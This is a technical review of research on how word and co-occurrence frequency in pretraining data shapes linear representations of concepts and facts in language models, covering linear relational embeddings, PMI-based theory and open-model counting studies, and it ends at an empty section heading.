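# How Word and Fact Frequency in Pretraining Data Shapes Linear Concept Representations

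## What is counted, and what "linear" means

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It turns each word it processes into long lists of numbers. Some concepts and facts have a simple geometric form in those numbers. For example, shifting the numbers in one direction may make the output more positive in tone, or one fixed formula may convert the numbers for any country into those for its capital. Other facts have no such form, even when the model predicts them correctly. Researchers have looked for the cause of this difference in pretraining, the long first stage of training on a very large collection of documents, and particularly in how often those documents mention the words involved.

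GPT-J, which Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki released in 2021, is a language model with six billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, fitted a linear formula to each of 47 kinds of fact in it. The formula for capitals gave the same answer as the full model for 88% of countries, while the formula for constellations did so for 41% of stars. People write far more about countries than about most stars. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, found that a star and its constellation appeared together an average of only about 21 times in the training data of another model, OLMo-7B. That model still named the right constellation 84% of the time when the prompt included five examples, so it had learned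 most of these facts in some form. Across relations, Merullo and colleagues found that a linear form becomes more likely as the joint count rises.

Such a correlation does not establish that frequency is the cause. It also depends on what the researchers count and which kind of linearity they measure.

### Tokens, hidden states and facts

Before a model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. A transformer, the network design behind most current language models, passes the tokens through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a new vector for every token, often a list of several thousand numbers, which researchers call a hidden state or activation. The last hidden state determines the prediction. In the notation of *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), the probability of the next token y after a context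 x is

Pr(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

Here λ(x) is the vector the model computes for the context x, and γ(y) is the fixed vector it stores for the token y. The larger the inner product of the two vectors, the more probable the token.

Much of the work on frequency concerns facts made up of a subject, a relation and an object. In "Miles Davis plays the trumpet", the subject is Miles Davis, the relation is *plays the instrument* and the object is the trumpet. This format suits the research because a program can search for the subject and object as strings, and because many facts share the same relation.

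### Directions, probes and affine maps

A concept or relation is linearly represented when a direction or an affine map in a model's activations captures it well. Researchers test for this in several ways, and the results may disagree.

The simplest linear representation of a concept is a direction. A vector v represents a concept if adding a positive multiple of it to a hidden state h raises the probability that the concept applies: Pr(concept | h + αv) > Pr(concept | h). Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch formalized this idea in 2024. Researchers apply it when they add a steering vector to a model's activations to push its output toward a concept or behaviour.

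A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained on activations to read out a property. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) lists examples including probes by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark that recover places and dates, and probes by Samuel Marks and Tegmark that separate true statements from false ones. A successful probe shows that the information is present and can be read out linearly, but not that the model uses it. Hernandez and colleagues also point out that a probe can learn the task on its own from its training examples and so overstate what the network contains. Researchers reduce this risk by training the same probe on a control task.

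*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes the claim that a layer represents its features linearly from the claim that a linear decoder can recover them. Probing studies tend to merge the two. The paper proves a quantitative gap between what linear and non-linear decoders can recover, so a failed linear probe does not by itself show that a feature lacks a linear representation.

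Researchers usually model a relation as an affine map, which multiplies the subject's vector by a matrix and then adds a constant vector. Unlike a single direction, an affine map can send each subject to a different object.

The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) credits Park and colleagues with a framework that connects the subspace, probing and intervention definitions of "linear". Applying an invertible matrix to the context vectors and a compensating matrix to the token vectors changes no predictions, so angles and lengths have no fixed meaning until the researcher chooses how to measure them. Park and colleagues proposed a "causal inner product" as the measure. According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), the hypothesis that models represent concepts linearly is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations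 they treat as the same.

### The linear relational embedding

Most of the evidence on frequency and factual relations uses a linear relational embedding (LRE), an affine map that approximates how a model gets from a subject's hidden state to the object of a relation. Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton proposed the underlying idea around 2000, and Hernandez and colleagues adapted it to transformers. They derive the map from the model itself in five steps:

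1. Write a prompt that evokes the relation. It starts with a few complete examples and ends with an unfinished one, such as "Miles Davis plays the".
2. Run the model and record two vectors. The vector s is the hidden state at the last token of "Miles Davis", at some middle layer. The vector o is the final hidden state at the end of the prompt, from which the model predicts "trumpet". Everything the network does in between is a function F, so that o = F(s, c), where c is the rest of the prompt.
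3. Compute the Jacobian of F at s. This is a matrix of slopes: each entry gives how fast one number in o changes when one number in s changes slightly.
4. Repeat for eight subjects of the same relation. The average Jacobian is the matrix W, and the average of F(s, c) − Js, where J is the Jacobian for that subject, is the constant vector b.
5. Multiply W by a number β greater than 1.

The result is o ≈ βWs + b. The first four steps average several first-order Taylor approximations, each of which replaces the curved function F with a straight one near a chosen point. The formula works for new subjects only if F is nearly straight.

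The factor β corrects for W underestimating the change between subjects. For four relations, Hernandez and colleagues found that the actual change between two subjects was 2.5 to 4.3 times as large as W predicted. They set β to 2.25 for GPT-J. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) also puts β into the constant, so the prediction is the average of F(sᵢ) + βJᵢ(s − sᵢ) over the example subjects sᵢ. Only the second term depends on the subject s named in the prompt. Without the scaling, the first term dominates and the formula gives nearly the same answer for every subject.

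Two scores measure how good the map is. The first, faithfulness, is how often the LRE gives the same top answer as the model itself. A map can therefore score perfectly while reproducing the model's mistakes, so Hernandez and colleagues tested only facts that the model got right. High faithfulness is also very easy to achieve when a model produces the same token for almost every subject, a problem Merullo and colleagues encountered in partly trained models.

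The causality score is how often editing a subject's hidden state through the LRE changes the model's answer to the intended one. Suppose the researchers want GPT-J to answer "guitar" for Miles Davis. They take the object vector o′ that the model computes for Cat Stevens, a guitarist, and run the map backwards to find the change in the subject that should produce it:

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

They add Δs to the hidden state of "Miles Davis" and run the rest of the network as usual. The edit succeeds if "guitar" becomes the top prediction. In one published example, GPT-J's continuation changed from "trumpet in his band" to "guitar live with his band". The researchers use an approximate inverse that keeps only the strongest components of W, because a full inverse magnifies the noise in the weak ones. The causality score is the stronger evidence, since a map could match the model's outputs without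 describing anything the model relies on.

In GPT-J, faithfulness and causality are correlated across relations (r = 0.84), at least at the layer that gives the best causality. Causality is usually higher, averaging 0.81 compared with 0.59 for faithfulness.

### How much relations differ

About half of the 47 relations had a faithfulness above 60%. The LRE matched the model more often than did either a linear regression on the same eight examples or a version that only adds a constant to the subject's vector. Faithfulness varies widely between relations, and Rohweder and colleagues found that it still does in OLMo 3 7B, a newer model.

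| Relation | Distinct answers | Faithfulness, GPT-J (Hernandez and colleagues) | Causality, GPT-J (Hernandez and colleagues) | Faithfulness, OLMo 3 7B (Rohweder and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country → capital | 24 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Country → currency | 23 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Musician → instrument | 6 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Star → constellation | 31 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
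| Company → headquarters | 163 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Person → mother | 962 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Company → chief executive | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.05 |

It matters which score a study cites. Merullo and colleagues write that fewer than 30% of stars fit the linear pattern, which matches the causality score in this table, not the faithfulness score. The dataset has 362 stars but only 24 countries in the capital relation, so the capital scores are coarse.

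The relations with the worst scores mostly have names of people or companies as answers. Hernandez and colleagues suggested, without appealing to frequency, that these sets of possible answers are too large for the model to encode linearly at one layer. GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method they tried matched its answers more than 6% of the time. The size of the answer set cannot fully explain the low scores, however, since the data contain only 31 constellations and 24 capitals.

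Part of the spread may come from the scoring. Hernandez and colleagues checked only the first token of each answer, and the names of the 968 fathers in their dataset begin with only 400 different tokens, so a map that correctly predicts "John" may still have the wrong father. It is also unclear what the maps capture when they work. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation and concluded that the maps extract broad, recurring properties instead of encoding distinct relations.

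### Counting words and pairs

Term frequency is how often a word or name occurs in the pretraining data. A co-occurrence count is how often two terms appear together, and its value depends on what "together" means. Take this invented document of twenty words:

"Arcturus is the brightest star in the northern sky. Sailors have steered by it for centuries. It lies in Boötes."

Developers usually cut training text into sequences of a fixed length, typically thousands of tokens. In this example, a sequence is ten words long, so the cut falls after "Sailors", and a window reaches five words to either side of a term.

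| Pair | Same document | Same training sequence | Same window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcturus, star | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Arcturus, sky | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Arcturus, Boötes | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The document states that Arcturus is in Boötes, but only the document count includes the pair, because the second sequence calls the star "it" instead of naming it. Counts per document can be too high, however, since they can include pairs whose two halves the model never processed together.

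In real corpora, document and sequence counts may differ little. Merullo and colleagues compared the two for OLMo's data and found a correlation of 0.99, with sequence counts about 6% lower. Both counts are proxies for how often the data state a fact. Merullo and colleagues rely on work by Hady Elsahar and colleagues, who found that the presence of a subject and an object in the same text is a fairly accurate sign that the text expresses the relation between them.

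Raw counts favour common words, since two very frequent words will meet often by chance. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this. It is the logarithm of how much more often two terms co-occur than they would if they were independent:

PMI(x, y) = log [ P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y)) ]

Suppose that in a corpus of one million documents, "France" appears in 20,000 and "Paris" in 10,000. By chance, both would appear in about 200. If both appear in 4,000, that is 20 times as many, and the PMI, the natural logarithm of this ratio, is about 3.0. Suppose also that "Arcturus" appears in 1,000 documents, "Boötes" in 500, and both in 200. The number expected by chance is 0.5, so the ratio is 400 and the PMI is about 6.0. "Arcturus" and "Boötes" appear together one-twentieth as often as "France" and "Paris" but have twice the PMI. A theory that PMI drives linear structure therefore makes different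 predictions from a theory that raw exposure drives it.

Counts are extremely uneven. Zipf's law states that a word's frequency is roughly proportional to one over its rank, so the tenth most common word occurs about ten times as often as the hundredth. This produces a long tail of terms, facts and concepts that each appear rarely. In the Pile, the text collection used to train GPT-J, Merullo and colleagues count about 3.6 million occurrences of "Australia", 561,005 of "Portuguese", 27,094 of "Princess Diana", 2,817 of "Boötes" and 48 of "Caroline Bright", the name of Will Smith's mother. Because of this range, researchers often work with the logarithm of a count.

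### Why the work depends on open data

Outsiders cannot count words in training data that a company keeps private. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues observed in *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) that the developers of systems such as GPT-4 had revealed little about their training data. Many other developers publish a model's weights (its trained parameters) but nothing about the text used to train it. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) distinguishes such "open-weights" models from fully open ones, whose developers also release the training data and code.

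OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, belongs to the fully open group. *OLMo* (2024) describes the release, which includes copies of the model saved at many points in training. *Dolma* (2024) documents its corpus, three trillion tokens of English from web pages, scientific papers, code, books, social media and encyclopedias. With the saved copies and the corpus, researchers can check how linear a relation was at a given point in training and how often its terms had appeared by then. GPT-J has no such record of its training order, but its corpus is public, and *The Pile* (2021) describes it as 825 GiB of English text from 22 sources.

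Relying on open models limits the scale that can be studied. Merullo and colleagues and Rohweder and colleagues compared linearity with corpus counts in models of one to seven billion parameters, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* acknowledges that open models still trailed the best systems.

Elazar and colleagues built What's In My Big Data (WIMBD) to count and search the contents of ten corpora, which total more than 35 terabytes. One part tallies the contents of a whole dataset, and the other is a search index that finds documents containing a string or combination of strings, which gives document-level counts of terms and their co-occurrences. WIMBD gives totals for a finished dataset, so Merullo and colleagues wrote a second tool, Batch Search, that goes through OLMo's training batches as the model received them. It searched about two trillion tokens for some 10,000 terms in roughly a day on 900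 processors. They did not have GPT-J's batches, so they used WIMBD's document counts for that model.

These counts have known flaws. Elazar and colleagues found that more than 60% of the documents in the Pile are duplicates, largely because its creators repeated some sources on purpose. A fact in a repeated source is therefore counted several times, though that may be correct if the model also trained on every copy. Names cause more errors because Rohweder and colleagues matched literal names without resolving aliases, so their counts miss texts that use a star's other name and combine people who share a name. Ambiguous names also affect models. Rohweder and colleagues found that OLMo 3 7B associated the star "rho01 Cnc" most strongly with computer-controlled machining.

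## Theory: how co-occurrence statistics can produce linear directions

Merullo and colleagues found that joint counts correlate with linearity, but this correlation does not explain how counts could produce a direction. Theorists have worked out one mechanism in detail for word embedding models, which are older and simpler than transformers. A word embedding model stores one fixed vector per word, whereas a transformer's hidden state for a word changes with the context. The best-known word embedding model is word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013. Its vectors complete analogies by arithmetic, so that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". The offset from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the offset from "king" to "queen", so gender has a direction, although word2vec's training objective does not reward this.

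### Word2vec and the PMI matrix

Word2vec training raises the inner product of two words' vectors when the words occur close together in the corpus, and lowers it for pairs drawn at random. In 2014 Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed that this objective reaches its minimum when the inner product of any two word vectors equals the words' PMI. Training therefore amounts to factorising the PMI matrix, which has a row and a column for every word and holds the PMI of each pair.

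The vectors can only approximate the table, because they have far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has words. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) used 200 dimensions for 10,000 words. What the vectors encode therefore depends on which approximation training finds. Vectors from the approximation with the smallest squared error completed only 8.4% of a standard set of analogies, compared with 68.0% for word2vec. PMI falls towards minus infinity as a joint count approaches zero, so a least-squares fit uses too much of its capacity on word pairs that almost never occur together.

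Karkada and colleagues replaced word2vec's loss function, the error that training minimises, with a polynomial that is close to it when the vectors are small. They could solve this version exactly. It factorises a slightly different table:

M*(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

M* is close to PMI for pairs that co-occur about as often as expected by chance, but it always stays between −2 and 2. In the earlier example, "Arcturus" and "Boötes" had twice the PMI of "France" and "Paris", but their M* is 1.99, compared with 1.81 for "France" and "Paris".

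The solution uses eigenvectors. An eigenvector of a table like this is a list of numbers, one per word, that changes only in scale when the table multiplies it, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. Eigenvectors with large eigenvalues describe the strongest patterns in the table. The k-th coordinate of word i is

w(i, k) = √λₖ · vₖ(i)

where vₖ is the eigenvector with the k-th largest eigenvalue, λₖ. A model with 200 dimensions keeps the 200 strongest patterns and drops the rest. The solution holds up to a rotation of all the vectors together, which changes no inner product.

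The approximation is good. On two billion tokens of Wikipedia, vectors computed directly from M* completed 66.3% of the analogies, nearly as many as word2vec. The strongest patterns correspond to topics. The words closest to the first pattern are personal names, and the next two patterns concern government and geography.

### A four-word example

Take the words man, woman, king and queen, in that order. Let g = (1, −1, 1, −1) record their gender and r = (−1, −1, 1, 1) record whether they are royal. Suppose that words of the same gender, or the same royal status, co-occur more often than chance predicts, and that the two effects add up:

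M = a·g·gᵀ + b·r·rᵀ

The term g·gᵀ is a table with 1 in the cell of any two words that share a gender and −1 in the others, and r·rᵀ does the same for royalty. With a = 0.25 and b = 1, the full table is:

| | man | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1.25 | 0.75 | −0.75 | −1.25 |
| woman | 0.75 | 1.25 | −1.25 | −0.75 |
| king | −0.75 | −1.25 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| queen | −1.25 | −0.75 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

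Multiplying M by g gives 4a·g, because g·g = 4 and g·r = 0. So g is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 4a = 1. By the same reasoning r is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 4b = 4, and all other eigenvalues are zero. Scaled to length one, the eigenvectors are g/2 and r/2, which gives each word the coordinates (√a × gender, √b × royalty):

- man = (0.5, −1)
- woman = (−0.5, −1)
- king = (0.5, 1)
- queen = (−0.5, 1)

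Then king − man + woman = (0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5, 1 + 1 − 1) = (−0.5, 1), which is queen. The same holds for any positive a and b. Here, adding (−1, 0) to the vector for a male word gives the vector for its female counterpart with the same royal status, so gender has the kind of direction that steering vectors require.

### When analogies hold in real text

Real text is less tidy than this table. In 2019 Kawin Ethayarajh, David Duvenaud and Graeme Hirst derived the analogy from a condition on ratios. For any word χ, let p(χ | king) be the probability of finding χ near "king". The analogy holds if, for every χ,

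p(χ | king) / p(χ | queen) = p(χ | man) / p(χ | woman)

If the table above holds PMI values, the condition is met, because "man" is about 1.65 times as likely to appear near "king" as near "queen", and also about 1.65 times as likely to appear near "man" as near "woman". The condition covers every word in the vocabulary, so it depends on much more than how often "king" and "queen" occur together.

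Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* that this derivation assumes the vectors have enough dimensions to reproduce the full PMI matrix. It also leaves open how close to equal the ratios must be and which analogies a model learns first. Their theory describes each word by d yes-or-no attributes, such as feminine, royal or plural. Each attribute multiplies the chance that two words co-occur by a factor that depends only on the two words' values for that attribute. The logarithm in PMI turns this product into a sum, as in the four-word table. The PMI matrix then has at most d + 1 non-zero eigenvalues, and every word's vector is an affine function of its attributes. Analogies therefore hold exactly, however strong each attribute is.

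How well analogies hold depends on whether the vectors approximate the ratio P(i, j)/(P(i)P(j)) or its logarithm. With the ratio, analogies are close to exact only when the attributes are all weak and similar in strength, and the vectors have no more than d + 1 dimensions. Korchinski and colleagues compared the two on Wikipedia text, using 19,544 test analogies in 13 families, and found that vectors built from the logarithm did better.

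The linear structure also persists when co-occurrence counts are deleted or made noisy. In a simulation with 12 attributes, Korchinski and colleagues kept a random 15% of the possible words, which discards over 97% of the table, and added noise to the remaining counts. Analogy accuracy stayed excellent once the vectors had at least 12 dimensions. In 2020, Hsiao-Yu Chiang and colleagues had found that analogies persist even after removing all text in which both words of a pair, such as "king" and "queen", occur together. Korchinski and colleagues ran a similar test on Wikipedia counts, deleting the joint counts for the pairs in each analogy family, and accuracy barely fell.

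Their explanation is that a direction depends on the whole co-occurrence table. With 12 binary attributes, there are 4,096 possible words and about 17 million cells. Deleting the joint counts of every pair that differs only in gender changes just 4,096 cells. The resulting perturbation grows as the square root of the number of words (64 here), while the eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of words, so the eigenvectors hardly change.

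This complicates the interpretation of Merullo and colleagues' correlation. In these models, how often a subject and its object co-occur has little effect on whether the relation between them is linear. Linearity depends mainly on how many other words vary with the same attribute. Countries do well on both measures, because a frequently mentioned country also has a language, a currency, cities and politicians whose names tend to appear with it. Few words vary with a star's constellation. If transformers work similarly, the subject-object co-occurrence count may partly be a proxy for the number of these related words. None of these papers tests that idea on factual relations in a transformer.

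### Months, years and family trees

Some concepts, such as the time of year, vary continuously rather than being yes-or-no attributes. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) finds that how often two months co-occur, relative to chance, depends mainly on the time between them. It proves that the eigenvectors of M* are then sine and cosine waves over the year. The two strongest complete one cycle per year, so they place the months on a circle. For historical years, which do not wrap around, the same argument gives an open curve.

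Linear probes still work on these shapes, even though a circle is not a single direction. A weighted sum of waves of increasing frequency can approximate a straight line, so a probe can recover the year of an event or the latitude of a city. Karkada and colleagues (2026) derived a bound on the probe's squared error that shrinks roughly as 1/r for years and 1/√r for places on a map, where r is the number of dimensions the probe uses. This could explain why Gurnee and Tegmark's linear probes recovered places and dates.

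Karkada and colleagues (2026) deleted every month–month co-occurrence from Wikipedia counts for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, then computed 1,000-dimensional vectors. The months, excluding the ambiguous word "May", still formed a circle in the right order. The order can be recovered from seasonal words. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. A handful of such words was enough, while non-seasonal words such as the numbers "one" to "seventeen" did not help.

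Their model of this effect shows what happens to word frequency. Suppose word i has a favourite time of year tᵢ, and its probability at time t is P(i)·[1 + h(t − tᵢ)], where h peaks at zero. Averaging over the year gives

PMI(i, j) = log [1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)]

where K depends only on h. The frequencies P(i) and P(j) have cancelled, so a rare seasonal word has the same PMI pattern as a common one. The eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, while deleting the month–month counts affects only 144 cells.

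*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) extends the approach to "is-a" relations, which link a specific concept such as *owl* to more general ones such as *bird* and *animal*. Using WordNet, a database that arranges English words in such hierarchies, Nava and Wyart found that co-occurrence relative to chance falls roughly exponentially with the distance between two words in the hierarchy. For an idealised tree in which every branch splits in two, they proved that each eigenvector can be chosen either to vary only with depth or to separate the two sides of a single split. If co-occurrence falls steadily with distance, the leading eigenvectors of the second kind are ordered from coarse splits to fine ones. In their tree of organisms, plants separate from animals before birds separate from fish.

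Nava and Wyart then tested the prediction on up to 5,000 sampled 15-word trees for each root concept. The leading eigenvectors of both word2vec-style vectors and the output vectors of Google's open-weights Gemma 2B matched the theory much better than a baseline with shuffled labels. Gemma's output vectors are the fixed token vectors γ(y), so the test does not cover the hidden states in which LREs operate. Each sampled word also had to be unambiguous and match a string in Gemma's token vocabulary. Such strings are mostly common words, so the test provides little evidence about rare words.

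Park and colleagues found that the vector for a parent concept, such as *animal*, is nearly perpendicular to the offset from *animal* to *bird*, and they attributed this to the function such vectors serve in the model. Nava and Wyart later reproduced the pattern from co-occurrence counts alone, so it is not evidence of a special mechanism for hierarchies.

### From word vectors to next-token prediction

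*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) develops a theory for language models, which predict the next token instead of fitting a table of word pairs. It assumes that each token corresponds to a unique combination of yes-or-no concepts, and that a context fixes some of these concepts and leaves others open. It then gives two reasons to expect linear directions.

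One reason comes from the prediction formula itself. Since Pr(y | x) is proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)),

ln [Pr(king | x) / Pr(queen | x)] = λ(x) · (γ(king) − γ(queen))

Suppose that in every context that leaves gender open, the log-odds of "king" versus "queen" equal the log-odds of "man" versus "woman". The king–queen and man–woman offsets then have the same inner product with every such context vector, so they are the same within the space those vectors span. Jiang and colleagues proved that this condition holds when concepts are statistically independent, but they acknowledge that it is strict. For example, a corpus that mentions kings far more often than queens, but men and women equally often, violates it.

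The other reason is a bias in gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights in small steps. When the context settles the gender, the wrong word's probability should be close to zero, so the difference above must keep growing. Training then resembles classifying contexts as "male" or "female". Earlier work showed that gradient descent on such tasks converges to the direction with the widest margin between the two classes. The offsets for "king" and "queen" and for "man" and "woman" separate the same contexts, so both converge to that direction. Jiang and colleagues proved that, if the context vectors stay fixed, the cosine similarity between the offsets approaches 1 as training continues. In their simulations, linear directions emerged even when the strict condition failed.

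This theory can't explain why countries and stars differ in how linearly they are represented, because it predicts that every concept acquires a direction in the limit of endless training. The simplified loss in the proof also gives every pair of words equal weight. An explanation of real models must account for how close training comes to that limit.

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, solved for the whole course of training in a small linear network. Their data have two concepts, shape and colour. The measure of linearity is α, the cosine similarity between the circle-to-square offset among red objects and the same offset among blue objects. The score ends at

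α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y))

where νₓ is the strength, in the inputs, of patterns that depend on shape and colour jointly, divided by the strength of patterns that depend on shape alone. The quantity ν_y is the same ratio for the training targets. If both ratios are 0.25, α ends at 0.6. It reaches 1 only if one of them is zero. Yang and colleagues also trained a deep image network whose α rose and fell during training and levelled off well below 1, which earlier theories had not predicted.

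Their model comes closer to explaining partial linearity, but it has no frequency effect because each of the four combinations of shape and colour has the same number of examples. A version with unequal numbers would be directly relevant to rare words and facts.

### Where raw frequency enters

PMI depends on a ratio of probabilities, so every PMI value and the four-word table would stay the same if the corpus were 100 times as large with the same proportions. In these theories, frequency can matter only through the ways training on finite data falls short of the ideal.

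One of these is counting error. If a pair co-occurs n times, chance moves the count by about √n, which gives both the count's relative error and the error in the PMI as about 1/√n. For "France" and "Paris", with 4,000 joint documents in the earlier example, the PMI error is about 0.016. For a pair that co-occurs 21 times, the average for a star and its constellation in OLMo's data, it is about 0.22. For a pair that co-occurs once, the error in the count is as large as the count itself.

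Rare words also produce misleading zeros. Two unrelated words that appear in 1,000 and 500 of a million documents should appear together in an average of 0.5 documents, so there is about a 61% chance that they never do. M* is then −2, the same value as for two common words that never appear together. Much of a rare word's row in the table therefore reflects missing data.

How much harm this does depends on whether the error affects a direction or one word's position along it. Korchinski and colleagues found that analogies survived random errors of about 1 in each cell's logarithm, roughly the error of a pair that meets once. But their errors were independent and equally large everywhere, whereas counting errors in a corpus concentrate in the rows of rare words. By the definition of an eigenvector,

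λₖ · vₖ(i) = Σⱼ M*(i, j) · vₖ(j)

so a word's position on direction k is a weighted sum over its whole row. Common words can establish the direction, and a rare word then has a noisy position on it. The noise depends on how often the rare word has met any informative word, not only on how often it has met one particular partner.

Frequency also affects representations through the loss. Karkada and colleagues (2025) showed that their approximation of word2vec minimises a weighted sum of squared errors over word pairs. Without correction, the weight of a pair is P(i, j) + P(i)P(j), so an error on "France" and "Paris" would add about 21 times as much to the loss as the same error on "Arcturus" and "Boötes". The exact solution assumes a correction that makes all weights equal, and no formula is known for arbitrary weights. Word2vec approximates this correction by randomly skipping frequent words,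 but standard language-model training has no such step, so frequent words probably shape a transformer more than the equal-weight theory implies.

Training time is a further route. In the exact solution, each eigenvector's pattern appears in the word vectors one after another, strongest first. Pattern k takes a time of about

τₖ = (1/λₖ) · ln(λₖ / s²)

where s² is the small variance of the vectors at the start. In the four-word example, with s² = 0.0001, the model learns royalty after about 2.6 units of time and gender after about 9.2. A model that stops at 5 units has a royalty direction and almost no gender direction. The order depends on the loss as well as the data, however. In the next-token model of *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025), a weighted squared loss makes training learn all the patterns at the same time.

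Having too few dimensions has the same effect as stopping early. With one dimension, the four-word model keeps only royalty, so "man" and "woman" have identical vectors. Concepts that few words reflect tend to have small eigenvalues, so they drop out first. Adding dimensions eventually stops helping. Karkada and colleagues (2025) found that within families of word pairs, such as verbs in two different forms, a few strong patterns supplied most of what the offsets had in common, and later dimensions contributed mainly noise.

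### Superposition and correlated features

Transformers seem to represent more concepts than they have dimensions, which interpretability researchers call superposition. Each concept, or feature, has its own direction, but the directions cannot all be perpendicular, so an active feature slightly disturbs the readings of others. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues studied this in toy models, small networks that compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. Much of that work, and of the later theory based on it, assumes that features are uncorrelated and rarely active. Under those assumptions, the best arrangement keeps the features' directions as far apart as possible, and a non-linear function called a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, removes the remaining interference.

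Minimising squared error puts rare features at a disadvantage in such a network. If a feature is on in a fraction p of examples, a network that ignores it and always outputs its average value has a mean squared error of p(1 − p). That is 0.16 for a feature present in 20% of examples and about 0.001 for one present in 0.1%. When the network lacks room to represent every feature, dropping the rare one adds much less error. However, rare features interfere with each other less often, because they are seldom active together.

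*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) replaced the uncorrelated features with words from real text. Each example records which of 10,000 frequent words appear in a passage of Wikipedia text (the WikiText dataset), and the network compresses and reconstructs this list. Interference can help with the reconstruction when words are correlated. "December" and "Christmas" tend to appear together, so if their directions overlap, the presence of "December" contributes to the correct reconstruction of "Christmas". In the trained network, related words formed clusters and the months formed a circle, as the PMI theories predict.

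Whether a linear decoder can recover the features depends on how tightly the network compresses them. In a smaller test with 12 features correlated in a ring, networks with fewer than 6 dimensions placed the features on a circle. Networks with 6 to 10 dimensions put them in opposite pairs and relied on the ReLU to separate them, and networks with 12 dimensions gave each feature its own perpendicular direction. With real words, the clusters were clear at 200 dimensions and weaker at 800. Clear clusters returned at 800 when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is common in language-model training, because sharing directions among correlated features needs smaller weights than keeping each feature separate.

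A rare feature may therefore take less capacity to represent if it correlates with common features than if it stands alone. Prieto and colleagues did not test this by frequency, and their vocabulary includes only the most frequent words, so it lacks the rare ones needed for the test.

### Why the theories give no count threshold

None of the theories above predicts a fixed number of co-occurrences at which a large transformer starts to represent a relation linearly. Merullo and colleagues measured the thresholds they report for open models. Counting error shrinks smoothly as 1/√n, with no natural cut-off. The other effects depend on how many words share an attribute, how many dimensions the model has, how long it trains and how it weights errors, so any cut-off would vary by model and relation.

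The closest thing to a frequency threshold comes from Karkada and colleagues (2025), who modelled the offsets in a family of word pairs as a shared signal plus random scatter. In such models, the signal abruptly becomes distinguishable from the scatter once it is strong enough relative to it. Karkada and colleagues do not convert the required strength into a number of occurrences.

The theories also don't directly model the hidden states in which researchers measure LREs. There is some evidence that pairwise counts matter for transformers. Several studies that Karkada and colleagues (2026) cited found that language models learn simple correlations between tokens before more complex ones, and Karkada and colleagues' own predictions for months and years matched hidden states in a large language model. But they derived those predictions for models with one vector per word, whereas a transformer's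 representation of a word can change with context. For example, they found that the months form a better circle in later layers when the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month. Nava and Wyart describe extending the theory to transformer training as an open problem.

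## Correlations in open models: co-occurrence counts and linear relation decoding

The theories don't predict the count at which a transformer starts to represent a relation linearly, so any such threshold has to be measured. Merullo and colleagues fitted linear relational embeddings (LREs), which are affine maps from a subject's hidden state to its object, in three open models. They compared the quality of each map with how often the relation's subjects and objects appeared together in the training data.

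### How the study worked

Merullo and colleagues started with the 25 factual relations in a dataset built by Hernandez and colleagues. These relations, such as country to capital and person to mother, contain 10,488 distinct subjects and objects. Merullo and colleagues dropped the relation from landmark to continent, leaving 24, because Antarctica is the answer for 74% of its landmarks and a map could score well by always returning "Antarctica".

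The researchers tested OLMo-7B, OLMo-1B (about one billion parameters) and GPT-J. For the two OLMo models, they used eight checkpoints (copies saved during training), the first trained on 41 billion tokens and the last on 2 trillion. For each checkpoint, they counted how often each subject and object had appeared in the same training sequence up to that point. For GPT-J, they tested only the final model and counted co-occurrences by document.

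They fitted a separate LRE for each relation and model on eight subjects, using prompts that contained five complete examples. Their main measure was the causality score, the success rate of edits made through the LRE. They tried many layers and ranks for the approximate inverse, and chose the layer by causality score.

Hernandez and colleagues fitted LREs only on facts that the model got right, but an early checkpoint gets few facts right. Merullo and colleagues therefore fitted LREs in OLMo-7B on examples that the model got all right, half right or all wrong. The average scores were about the same in all three cases, so the researchers could use early checkpoints without filtering the examples. This check left out relations for which OLMo-7B made too few mistakes, so it covers the easiest relations poorly.

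### The size of the correlation

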